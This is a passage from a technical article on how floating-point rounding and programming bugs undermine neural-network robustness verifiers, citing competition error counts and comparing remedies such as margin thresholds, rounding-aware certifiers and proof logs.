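In the 2025 competition, the combined count of incorrect results and missing counterexamples was 55 for SobolBox, five for NeuralSAT and two for CORA. SobolBox's count has little to do with rounding, because the tool samples inputs and reports a proof if the resulting outputs stay within the permitted range. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

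Kaulen and colleagues also found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware. Some violated the property on the machine that found them but not on the one that checked them. The organizers therefore published a second ranking, which accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶:

| Tool | Errors with no tolerance | Errors with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
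|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

For every tool, the increase in errors equals the number of proofs for which it lost credit. The tolerance turned 433 accepted proofs into errors, 51 of them from tools other than SobolBox. Some of those 51 proofs may still be correct. If a network's smallest margin is 0.0000005, the network is robust, but a check with this tolerance would accept a counterexample. The 51 cases show that some competition properties are close enough to the boundary for rounding to matter. α,β-CROWN had no errors in either ranking.

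The 2026 rules deal with this by requiring a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so the rule makes borderline decisions repeatable but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

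Programming errors were more prominent that year. Agate had 955 incorrect results, and its developer reports a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. It received credit for 254 proofs and no counterexamples. The safeNLP benchmark accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results and 54 of nnenum's 58. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result was on SoundnessBench. These totals again combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples, so they can't give a rate of false certificates.

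### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to prove that the margin exceeds a positive threshold δ. This takes little extra computation, but the verifier loses every certificate with a bound between 0 and δ. The threshold also works only if the error estimate used to set it is accurate. A value of 10⁻⁵ might be large enough for an ordinary network but too small for one of Murray's altered networks. Jia and Rinard warn that tuning such parameters can't solve the problem.

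Murray instead calculates a threshold for each image from the network's weights, using a standard bound on the rounding error of a sum that holds for any order of addition. For the four-number sum at the start of this section, the bound is about 6, so it covers both of the results 2 and 0. Using this bound avoids the weakness of outward rounding that Szász and colleagues exploited. The resulting certifier rejected all the false certificates Murray had found, but it certified nothing at the standard radii on the altered networks.

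On ordinary networks, the cost varies. The table shows verified accuracy in percent, first ignoring rounding and then allowing for it in single precision. DeepPoly's figures come from GPUPoly, a version that runs on a GPU and adds rounding terms throughout its calculation:

| Network | Lipschitz, no rounding | Lipschitz, single precision | DeepPoly, no rounding | DeepPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
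| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 41.26 | 0.02 |

Most of DeepPoly's loss comes from rounding terms that accumulate through the network's eight or more hidden layers. When Murray ran the analysis in double precision and included only part of the single-precision error, DeepPoly's result still fell to 17.49% on Fashion MNIST and 3.00% on CIFAR-10. The two methods certify different regions, so the change within each method is more informative than the difference between them.

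Comparing the deployed network's hidden values with those from a double-precision run raised the Lipschitz method's CIFAR-10 result from 16.96% to 25.57%. Using the same run to limit the size of the hidden values across the region raised it further, to 27.52%. Neither method loses any certificates if the deployed network itself runs in double precision, but neither can certify anything if it runs in half precision (16 bits). As an alternative, Jia and Rinard suggest using quantized networks that avoid floating-point arithmetic altogether.

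Proof logs address errors in the verifier. A branch-and-bound verifier could record every split and the multipliers used to prove each case. A separate, much simpler program could then check that the cases cover the region and recompute each dual bound in exact arithmetic. Because of weak duality, it would not need to repeat the optimization. But the log grows with the search, and the quadrotor proof described earlier had 1.1 billion cases. The competition's organizers call mandatory proofs of this kind a long-term goal. Checking the log would catch a solver's rounding errors and many programming errors, but the proof would still apply only to the network computed in real arithmetic unless the checker also allowed for rounding in deployment.

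Verified certifiers apply the same idea to the whole program. Tobler and colleagues estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much work as writing it, so they chose the Lipschitz method partly for its simplicity. With exact fractions, computing the spectral norm of the CIFAR-10 network's first layer took tens of hours. Murray reduced the computation for the whole network to 19.5 seconds by using double precision and adding a proved bound on the rounding error. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a Python program without a machine-checked proof. The theory also assumes that the processor rounds each operation in the standard way, which specialized AI hardware may not do.
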